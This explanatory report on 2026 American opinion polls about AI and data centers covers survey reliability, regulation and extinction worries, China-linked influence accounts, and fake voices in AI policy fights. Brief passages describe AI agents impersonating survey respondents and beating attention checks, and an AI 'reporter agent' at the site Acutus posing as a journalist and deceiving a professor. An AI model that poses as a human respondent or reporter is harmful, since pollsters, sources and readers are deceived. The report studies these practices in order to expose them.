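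A later study found that AI agents were not yet infiltrating online surveys. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who was not involved, called the analysis "rigorous" but thought that coordinated fraud by humans was part of a broader problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives good evidence for this. In it, the researcher Litman describes online groups where people trade tips on getting into surveys and buy and sell worker accounts. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money.

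The critics seem right that getting many agents onto a panel and keeping them there is harder than having them answer the questions. Persona networks have the same problem with social media accounts. But fraudsters already buy and sell human workers' accounts, and an agent could use one of those. Models have also improved much since Westwood's test, so attention checks are now a very weak defense. Pollsters have to rely more on verifying participants' identities and on including some questions whose true answers for the whole population are already known.

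### Probability samples

A probability sample is drawn at random from a known population, so people cannot volunteer for it. For example, in February the Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 5,119 adults about AI, all of them members of its American Trends Panel. Pew recruits the panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, so an operator with a million fake personas cannot get them invited.

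This protection isn't complete. A real panel member could let a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. Most people who receive an invitation ignore it, and those who accept may differ from the rest in ways that weighting doesn't fix. The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of 1,320 people it would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,320) ≈ 2.7 percentage points,

and weighting usually makes it somewhat larger.

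A survey also can't show where an opinion came from. If fake accounts had persuaded a million real people to oppose data centers, a survey with a perfect random sample would correctly count those people as opponents.

### Opposition to local data centers

American opinion has changed more on data centers, which house the computers AI runs on, than on any other AI subject. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) asked about them in late winter. Annenberg repeated its question in the summer for *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

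| Survey | Interviews in 2026 | Oppose | Neither | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring | Feb. 17–March 20 | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 71% | not offered | about 25% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer | June 16–July 19 | 61% | 25% | 14% |

Annenberg offered a neutral answer and Gallup did not, so the ten-point drop from the Gallup result to the summer one is not good evidence that opposition fell. In March, offering a neutral answer made a difference of 22 points, which suggests that most people without a firm opinion choose "oppose" when they have to choose. The dates are also easy to get wrong, because Gallup didn't publish its March result until May 13.

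Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. Opposition in the Annenberg surveys rose by 12 points, from 49 to 61 percent. The summer survey had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the margin for a difference between two such surveys is about 5 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Fake participants are also an unlikely explanation, because nearly a quarter of the people in the summer survey would have had to be fake opponents to produce that rise with no real change in opinion.

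Other pollsters found similar trends. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports on Pew's survey of 10,548 adults in July and August. Since January, the share who thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment had risen from 39 to 54 percent, and the share who thought them mostly bad for nearby quality of life from 30 to 49 percent. In surveys by Change Research (2026), voters supported local data centers by 51 to 26 percent in March 2025 but opposed them by 65 to about 25 percent in April 2026. Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) found that opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October.

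Opposition in other polls has mostly been close to 60 percent. A YouGov poll for The Economist found 60 percent, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, and a Rasmussen Reports poll found 57 percent after the November midterms (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*). Some of these surveys use opt-in panels, but their results agree with those of the random samples. That is a reason to think AI agents haven't badly distorted them on this question, although a small distortion would be hard to detect.

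Researchers disagree about why people object to data centers. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 people, in which Americans were divided and seemed to judge data centers like any other big industrial project. By October 2026, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) had come to nearly the opposite conclusion, based on a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concluded that people judge the other facilities on their merits but treat a data center as a chance to judge the AI industry.

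Opinion may have changed between the two studies. But the Annenberg surveys suggest that hostility to AI didn't cause the recent rise in opposition to data centers, because general opinions of AI hardly changed while that opposition grew. Opposition was also about the same among heavy AI users (60 percent) and people who never use AI (64 percent), even though heavy users were much less pessimistic about AI's future effect on the country.

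### How wording and sponsors change the results

Three surveys from 2026 arrived at 71 percent, but each measured something different. In Gallup's survey, 71 percent of respondents opposed AI data centers in their area. A Marquette Law School poll gave voters only two options, and 71 percent said that the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits rather than the reverse. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reported that 71 percent "say data centers need stronger rules or limits on construction".

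The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, found that 42 percent of voters thought data centers were beneficial but needed stronger rules, 29 percent thought communities should limit them because the costs outweigh the benefits, and 14 percent thought communities should support them. ARI added the first two figures, which total 71 percent. An industry group could just as fairly have added the first and third and announced that 56 percent of voters see benefits in data centers.

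Groups on all sides can also get friendlier answers through what they ask:

- Climate Power (2026), an environmental advocacy group, asked whether voters had a favorable opinion of data centers in general, and 39 percent did while 35 percent did not. In an earlier survey, reported in Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), voters supported data centers "powered by clean energy" by a margin of 25 points.
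- The Rainey Center, a think tank, told voters that modern data centers reuse their water much as car washes do. Afterwards 37 percent said they had become more supportive and 6 percent less.
- The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 57 percent would ban a local data center if it came with no AI-specific rules. Only 38 percent preferred a ban when the alternative was a data center with strict safety standards.

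The AI Policy Institute campaigns for such standards, so it offered voters the alternative it wanted them to choose. To its credit, it published both results side by side. The Rainey Center's method is weaker, because people who have just read a favorable statement can easily guess which answer the pollster wants. A better method would be to show the statement to a random half of the participants and then ask everyone the same question.

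Some changes in a poll's wording affect the results much more than others. When Change Research mentioned AI in its question, 55 percent opposed data centers nationally, compared with 51 percent when it didn't, and opposition to local ones barely differed. Caltech gave random groups different descriptions of a large data center, one of which compared its electricity use to that of 100,000 homes, and more than 60 percent of each group were opposed. Mentioning a personal cost has a large effect. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent supported a local data center, but only 23 percent did if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill.

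### Regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and polls find this under many wordings. In the summer Annenberg survey, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 percent said about the right amount and 8 percent said too much. Majorities of Democrats (80 percent), independents (61 percent) and Republicans (58 percent) chose "too little". This is a good question because it gives people an easy way to say that they are satisfied or that regulation has gone too far.

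Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on September 30, 2026, reports higher figures. Ninety-one percent of respondents said it was important for the country to establish "guardrails" for AI, a word vague enough that almost anyone can agree with it. On a more demanding question, 86 percent still favored making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development.

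People agree much less about how far to go. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proved safe. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The surveys took place about a year apart, but their results are compatible because many people who would accept a pause would choose something milder if they could.

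Similarly, voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 to 21 percent. A moderate option often wins when placed between two extremes, and the sponsor chooses the extremes. So these figures are better evidence that voters reject both alternatives than that they support the institute's particular standards.

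### Where extinction ranks among people's worries

Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Other surveys found much lower figures. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked about technology in general. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an online magazine.

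| What people said | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% |
| Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 41% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is one of my two most important issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% |

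Timing may explain some of the difference, because Quinnipiac's survey followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. But the questions also set very different standards. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could reasonably be "very concerned" and still say it isn't likely. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion of an earlier YouGov poll, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the pollster's "how concerned" wording probably biased the results. The words "could potentially" in Quinnipiac's question also make it easier to agree.

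Whatever the exact level of concern about human extinction, people worry more about other harms. YouGov found that 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 76 percent about government surveillance, about twice as many as were concerned about the end of the human race. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which AI ranked above climate change and cyberterrorism, but the fears about AI were about its effects on politics and the economy.

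Worry about extinction is also becoming partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023. Liberals' concern has since risen to 61 percent, while conservatives' has barely changed, at 44 percent.

Few people treat the risk of extinction from AI as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely did not name AI as one of their top two issues. This group made up 25 percent of all voters in the poll. They may feel that nothing can be done, or they may not have meant their answer very seriously. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see AI affect their own lives.

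## Did Chinese accounts create American opposition to data centers?

No. People who were probably in China posed as Americans on X and posted complaints about data centers, but hardly anyone seems to have seen the posts. Opposition was already strong before they appeared and kept growing after they stopped. Some politicians and investors separately claim that China pays American groups to oppose data centers. Little public evidence supports this claim, although the records that could settle it are mostly private.

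### The two clusters in OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) came out on June 10 and describes two groups, or "clusters", of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. (PRC stands for People's Republic of China.)

OpenAI called the first cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators were probably social media staff at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China. They asked for short English comments and images that blamed data centers for rising electricity bills, which then appeared on X from accounts posing as Americans. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026), the cartoons showed executives and robots carrying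 bags of money while ordinary people paid the costs.

The operators based these posts on real news. They asked for comic strips about a regional newspaper's report on a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to commit to being available in a future year. Other posts linked to local coverage of the 2027/2028 auction held by PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The price hit the maximum allowed, $333.44 per megawatt per day, and PJM still fell short of its reliability target, as The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports.

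How much data centers raise household bills is disputed. The Daily Wire cites an Institute for Energy Research study of all 50 states that found no statistical link between the density of data centers and higher electricity costs. But the operators' clearest deception was about who they were. When X exposed the accounts in August, it did not call any of their claims false.

Besides their work on data centers, the operators asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, to encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to criticize the country.

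The operators had more ambitious plans for Facebook than anything they are known to have done on X. A work report they uploaded to ChatGPT recommended posting about daily life to make the personas believable, having the accounts interact with one another, buying advertisements, and keeping backup accounts in case Facebook removed the first ones. OpenAI does not say whether they carried out this plan.

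The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that accused the United States of using tariffs and technology policy to dominate other countries. The operators told ChatGPT to draw Trump but leave out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The operators' vocabulary suggested a connection to China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish who employed them. A related set of X accounts falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised.

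In its discussion of "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI's report put this activity in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, because it stayed on one platform and most of the posts got little or no engagement. The report's discussion of the data center cluster gives no separate rating. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had rated the campaigns 1 and 2. A rating of 2 for the data center cluster would fit OpenAI's statement that the cluster's content appeared on several platforms, but would not mean that more people responded. Nimmo, who now leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that the debate had already existed and that he saw no signs the operation had succeeded.

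### Whether China wanted to slow American data centers

OpenAI compares the campaigns to an earlier one about rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. In 2022 a Chinese network known as Spamouflage or Dragonbridge used fake accounts to attack the Australian company Lynas over its planned processing plant in Texas. It then targeted one Canadian and one American company after announcements about new production in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant concluded that the network was trying to damage competitors of China's rare earths industry.

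China's 2021 five-year plan made rare earth materials a priority, and the Communist Party's recommendations for the next plan did the same for AI. So it is plausible that Chinese officials would want to make trouble for American AI companies, and "Tech and Tariffs" fits that motive well.

The evidence about data centers is less clear. A contractor who had to produce comments might have chosen the subject simply because Americans were already arguing about it. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who co-wrote the study of the Yard Signs network, told NPR that Chinese state media seemed much more intent on promoting China's own data centers. He thinks China cares more about what Americans think of China than about their local disputes. Technical records are also limited evidence of motive. DiResta points out that they may show that a network operates from China without showing whether the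 government directs it.

The findings show that somebody with Chinese government clients tried out this message on Americans, but not that Beijing has a policy of stopping American data centers.

### X's announcement and Linvill's check

On August 27, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese "bot farm", a large set of automated or centrally run accounts. A small share of the accounts had posted about AI and energy. Linvill then searched a Clemson database of posts from suspended X accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and gave his results to Business Insider. The Next Web reports both sets of figures.

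| | Number |
|---|---|
| Accounts in the suspected farm | about 200,000 |
| Accounts that posted about AI and energy | 200 (0.1% of the farm) |
| Accounts Linvill identified among the 200 | at least 59 |
| Engagement with those 59 accounts | none |
| Posts with the hashtag | 90, all from January |
| Views of X's announcement | 3.2 million |

Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Some of the posts had already appeared in OpenAI's report, and Linvill said the two cases were "very, very clearly connected". The operation X announced in late August was therefore at least partly the one OpenAI had described in June, which seems to have ended in January.

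If each of the 90 posts had been viewed 40 times, about as often as a typical post from the Yard Signs network, they would have had 3,600 views in total. X's announcement had nearly 900 times as many. Because the announcement included screenshots, X almost certainly showed the operators' cartoons to far more people than the operators did.

Linvill concluded that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers". This goes slightly further than his evidence, because someone can read a post without liking or sharing it. His search also found only some of the 200 accounts, and it would have missed posts that used other hashtags. It covered only X, so it provides no evidence about the Facebook plan. But accounts that X suspended after two or three posts had little chance to gain followers, and few people would have found the posts by searching for "capacityauction".

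X could have filled most of these gaps. It did not name the accounts or their operators, explain the connection to China, or say how many people the posts had reached. DiResta asks whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign against data centers or one theme in a much larger spam operation. The answer depends on what the other 199,800 accounts were posting, which X has not disclosed. She still thinks X was right to act, since a fake network that nobody follows yet may build an audience if the platform leaves it alone.

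Both companies also have a stake in data centers. OpenAI needs them to run its models, and X's owner, Elon Musk, needs them for his AI businesses. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a large technology company with a "vested interest".

That is a good reason to want outside confirmation, but it casts more doubt on some of the companies' findings than on others. OpenAI would have gained from finding that China was behind the opposition, but it found that the campaign had failed, which makes its judgment about reach more credible. Linvill's search also supports that judgment. OpenAI's identification of the operators, however, depends on private account records that outsiders haven't checked.

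### How the finding changed as people repeated it

Two days after OpenAI published its report, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) predicted in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* that the report would strengthen Republican and pro-AI claims of foreign meddling. Some coverage did strengthen those claims, regardless of what OpenAI had concluded. SlashGear's headline, *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, attributes to the company a causal claim that Nimmo had explicitly rejected.

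The pattern repeated in August. The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* presents influence as fact, but the story calls organic opposition "very real" and notes that the campaigns OpenAI found had failed to catch on. Alabama Daily News then cited Axios and wrote that bot farms "are fueling Americans' distrust" of data centers. The headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* also said the farm had posted "to thousands of followers", although Craig Hale noted on the same site that X had given no figures for reach.

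Other outlets reported the news accurately in the same space. The headline of TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) adds that many Americans already share those fears.

The stronger version also appears in a public database of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entry, *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (OECD, 2026), is labeled "AI generated." It describes the posts as misinformation and lists harm to communities as a result, whereas X had said only that the accounts were posting in a way that "could manipulate" the debate. Someone who later uses the database to count successful manipulation campaigns may include this one, even though it apparently had no audience.

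According to DiResta, politicians soon talked as if all 200,000 accounts had been manufacturing opposition to data centers, a thousand times the number X had reported. She compares this to how some people on the left dismissed opponents as "Russian bots" after 2016.

### The claim that China pays the opposition

Claims that Chinese money was funding opposition to data centers began before either company published anything about fake accounts. In May 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". On *All-In*, a podcast popular with technology investors, the fund manager Gavin Baker said it was starting to seem that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR report, notes that many of the wealthy people promoting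 the theory have direct or indirect investments in AI.

The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality whose company is behind Stratos, a data center project in Utah. The original plan covered an area about twice the size of Manhattan. O'Leary said his staff had studied IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a firm that helps Democratic candidates. Both organizations denied the accusation.

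An IP address can suggest where someone is connecting from, but not who pays them. It would be no surprise to find Utah political groups connecting from Utah. An employee of the alliance said O'Leary had also claimed that millions of dollars were coming from the CCP. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. These documents don't rule out a later payment, since the dispute over Stratos came in 2026, and public tax filings generally don't name donors. But O'Leary, who made the accusation, did not respond when NPR asked him about it.

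The wider theory relies heavily on a May report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry. The institute claimed that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists with alleged Chinese backing were working together against data centers. NPR found little direct evidence in the report that such a campaign existed or had much effect. Several groups named in the report denied receiving Chinese money.

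Many of the claims concern Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing nonprofits in the United States. In *Cotton to DOJ* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), Cotton wrote that Singham's network had opposed American AI infrastructure for years and that investigations had found the Chinese government to be its "ultimate paymaster". If the groups had concealed Chinese government funding, that would be a serious case of hidden sponsorship, but the people who agreed with them would still be real.

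Cotton also wrote that foreign-funded charities had reportedly given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, with a "significant portion" going to those leading the campaign against data centers. The figure covers foreign money in general, and Cotton didn't say in the letter how much came from China or how much the groups spent on data centers. An environmental group might, for example, receive a large grant for work on forests and also oppose a local data center.

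Linvill said he couldn't rule out that China was quietly paying influencers or others, but he saw no need for it to do so, because the people talking about data centers were "real people with real passions". Asking prosecutors and tax officials to investigate is reasonable because they can obtain bank records that researchers can't, but some of the people who asked had already publicly stated a conclusion.

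### How officials used the claims

In early June, before OpenAI's report came out, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. They wrote of "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns", according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. The material they cited mostly concerned funding relationships, overlapping messages and alleged shared ideology, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*.

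One of the reports they cited was *Manufactured Outrage*, in which the advocacy group Power The Future accused national environmental organizations and billionaire donors of working against data centers while pretending that the fights were purely local. That may be a fair criticism of some campaigns, but national organizations aren't foreign, and neighbors who accept their help may already have objected to the project.

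Cotton's letter, dated the same day as OpenAI's report, asked the Justice Department to investigate. Cotton acknowledged that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources, which many later versions of the accusation left out. In July, Representative Gooden's office (2026) published a letter that went far beyond data centers, asking the department to check whether groups involved in "AI-related advocacy" were properly disclosing money connected to hostile governments.

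On September 14, after X's announcement, President Trump wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it, according to Reuters' *Trump says there is a ‘sick conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). China could benefit if the United States built fewer data centers, but that doesn't show that it started the opposition to them.

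That same week the Justice Department issued a warning about foreign agents. It told people to notify the government if they further a foreign power's goals in "any public activity", including demonstrations, according to *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026). Klippenstein, a journalist critical of the administration, interprets this as a threat to opponents of AI, although the warning didn't name any particular protests. The Foreign Agents Registration Act normally applies to people who act at a foreign government's request or under its direction or control, so a resident who opposes a data center because of the noise doesn't become an agent of China just by wanting the same outcome as Chinese officials.

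On September 23, two House committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the Internal Revenue Service to investigate the tax-exempt status of several nonprofits. *Letter to IRS about allegedly CCP-linked nonprofits* (ICNL, 2026), a summary by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, says the chairmen accused the groups of "peddling disinformation campaigns" and cited the reports by OpenAI and the Bitcoin Policy Institute. OpenAI had found fake accounts probably run by a company in China, but it did not connect them to any American nonprofit.

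The headline of a Fox News article on the letter, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026), implies that Americans already opposed data centers before the Chinese accounts got involved. The remaining question is whether the accounts increased that opposition.

### Whether the accounts explain the opposition

The timing makes it very unlikely that these accounts created the opposition. According to the research group Data Center Watch, local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. The posts that Linvill found date from January 2026. Opposition to local data centers then rose by 12 points between the Annenberg surveys of late winter and summer, by which time the posts were months old. Twelve percent of American adults is roughly 32 million people, far too many for 90 posts with no engagement to have persuaded.

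This argument works only against the fake accounts. If Singham's groups had been campaigning for years, as Cotton wrote, they could have contributed both before and after January. But a network of left-wing groups is unlikely to be the main reason for opposition that is also strong among conservatives. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant who used to work for Twitter, told Axios that if Greg Abbott and Kathy Hochul agree on something, it is "probably not a Chinese psyop". Abbott is the Republican governor of Texas, and Hochul is the Democratic governor of New York.

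Abbott froze data center construction in Texas in August. When Fox News asked him whether China was driving the concerns, he accepted that it was trying to influence the debate but said he had acted after "listening to and working with constituents". Politicians often say that voters persuaded them, and Abbott couldn't know everything those voters had read. But the projects also needed five times as much power as the state could supply, which gave him a reason to act that didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

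Much of the opposition also takes place in person. By July, protests had reached 42 states, and residents were filling local council meetings. Organizers can fake attendance too, as Entergy's hired actors showed in New Orleans, but doing so in hundreds of towns would be expensive and hard to keep secret.

In Utah, five residents of the county where O'Leary plans to build Stratos sued with help from Alliance for a Better Utah, saying that officials had not adequately consulted them. O'Leary eventually agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

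## Who has used fake or hidden voices in the fight over AI rules?

In the best-documented cases, the fake or hidden voices helped the AI industry. These voices included a news site written almost entirely by AI, more than 400 apparently invented people who sided with the chipmaker Nvidia, and dozens of influencers who were probably paid for posts that didn't mention a sponsor. Groups that warn about AI also fund creators, and it is less clear how much those creators' viewers know about the funding. In most of these cases, the evidence that someone misled the public is stronger than the evidence about who ordered it.

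Much of the evidence comes from Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of OpenAI. The group's point of view doesn't make its investigations wrong, and they often use public code and links that other people can check. But because it mostly investigates the AI industry, most of the misconduct it finds will be there, so the number of known cases on each side is a poor guide to which side deceives people more.

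Several cases involve Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates). It has spent millions against candidates who favor regulating AI. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its sister organization, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

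### A news site without reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted comments on an AI bill in Tennessee for a publication called The Wire by Acutus. Chen offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project. Johnston reports in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that he could find no journalist of that name connected with Acutus.

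Acutus had opened on December 29, 2025, and had published 94 articles without a byline or a named editor, describing them as "independent reporting". The AI-text detector Pangram classified 69 percent of the articles as wholly AI-written, another 28 percent as partly AI-written, and the remaining three articles as human-written. Detector errors can't explain this result. If Pangram wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, it would have flagged about five of 94 human-written articles, not 91.

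The site's code supports this. Johnston found parts of Acutus's private editing system in files that every visitor's browser downloads, including a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site also exposed a record of how it had made each article. An automated reviewer listed problems with the drafts, and whoever ran the site typically made the first and last corrections 44 seconds apart, then published about 10 seconds later. For 42 of the 94 articles, the reviewer's overall verdict was still "needs_revision".

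The evidence that Chen was a program is less direct. The code refers to a "reporter agent", and Pangram classified the email as AI-written, but a person could have signed an invented name to a chatbot's draft. Either way, the site fooled at least one expert. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as the work of "a number of independent journalists".

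Hardly anyone seems to have read the site. Johnston found only four links to it on X, which would put it in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. But the site may also have been intended for AI systems. Acutus allowed AI companies' crawlers to collect its articles, included a file meant to help language models use them, and offered the articles free to other publishers. A chatbot or a small newspaper could therefore have passed on an Acutus story to people who had never heard of the site, although Johnston gives no example of this.

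Acutus could also pressure people directly. John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus named the clients of Sherman's separate video business and said it had asked each of them whether they intended to keep working with him. A real newspaper might also have criticized the remark, but a message from a supposed reporter can drive away a client even if nobody reads the article.

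### The trail from Acutus to Leading the Future

Johnston argues that Leading the Future was behind the articles about AI, based on connections through a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs. Patrick Hynes, who runs the firm, had written or reposted two of the four X posts that linked to Acutus. The site quoted Hynes as a source and published articles that suited Novus clients, such as the drug industry's trade group. Novus also listed as a client Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future.

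None of these steps shows a payment. For the whole argument to be right, Novus must have run Acutus, Targeted Victory must have ordered the AI articles from Novus, and it must have done so for Leading the Future. If the first were 80 percent likely, and each of the others were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%.

Only about 15 percent of the articles on Acutus were about AI. Others favored the cryptocurrency lobby, real estate groups and Republican Senate candidates, so the site looks more like a service with many clients than one built for the fight over AI.

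According to Obsolete, a newsletter that is highly critical of OpenAI, the super PAC Leading the Future replied, "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article." It said that a vendor appeared to have used Acutus and that it had stopped working with that vendor. The reply makes it likely that a contractor for the super PAC did use the site, so the main dispute is over who knew about it.

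The denial is plausible, because contractors sometimes deceive the public without telling their clients how, as seems to have happened in the net neutrality case. But a watchdog group can't demand internal documents the way the New York attorney general could in that case. The denial also fits the body of Johnston's article, which says the super PAC "may be using Acutus", better than the headline, which says the super PAC appears to be funding the site.

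### Two accounts on opposite sides

A false-flag account poses as a member of the side its operator wants to discredit. In June 2026 Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that two anonymous X accounts were connected to the same political network. "Doomers are dumb" ridiculed people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, while "John Doomer" posted as one of them.

The John Doomer account made the people it claimed to represent look dangerous. According to the report, as quoted in Obsolete, one post answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Another compared Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to a caterpillar that wears the bodies of the insects it kills. The rifle picture appeared two weeks before an attack on Altman, and people associated with the super PAC blamed this sort of language for the attacks on him. If the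 same people ran the account, they were producing the kind of rhetoric they condemned, though the attacker may not have seen any of it.

The main weakness is the link between the accounts and the super PAC, which critics of the industry have described in three different ways. Obsolete writes that Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to both accounts. *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, a newsletter from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, says in its headline that the super PAC was funding the accounts, but its text ties them to "people connected to" the super PAC. The differences matter because an employee might run an offensive joke account without an employer's money or approval. Neither newsletter names the person who wrote the posts or describes a payment for them.

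The Tech Oversight Project also says that the people who spread the content were almost exclusively affiliates of Leading the Future. It names Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's leaders, and Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. Reposting a joke doesn't show who wrote it, but an anonymous account whose audience is one small professional circle is more likely to belong to someone in it.

Another, more innocent explanation is that John Doomer was a parody. The account boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centers' cooling, which many readers would take as a joke. The rifle picture is harder to recognize as a joke. A parody becomes a false flag when its readers, or people who quote it later, mistake its author for a sincere member of the other side.

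Johnston also found that bot accounts named Melanie, with pornographic profiles, were boosting posts by organizations that Leading the Future supports. This is weak evidence against the organizations, because anyone can buy fake engagement for someone else's post, and spam accounts often interact with strangers to look active.

### Invented supporters of Nvidia

The largest group of invented people in the fight over AI rules sided with Nvidia. *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (Johnston, Model Republic, November 2026) describes more than 400 apparent sockpuppets on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They posed as people such as day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times about Nvidia and related subjects, mostly against export controls, the rules that limit which AI chips American companies may sell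 to China. They also attacked Anthropic for its views on AI safety and dismissed calls to slow the industry down.

Some of the accounts gave themselves away by repeating one another. After the Financial Times published a damaging story about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, six of them defended him in nearly the same words. X listed about 80 percent of the accounts as based in the United States, but nearly all of those listings carried a warning that the location might be wrong.

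The network's main target was Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who supports export controls. Dozens of accounts sent McGuire more than 100 replies in about a year, or roughly two a week. That volume would not look much like a mass movement, but the network also insulted members of Congress who criticized chip sales.

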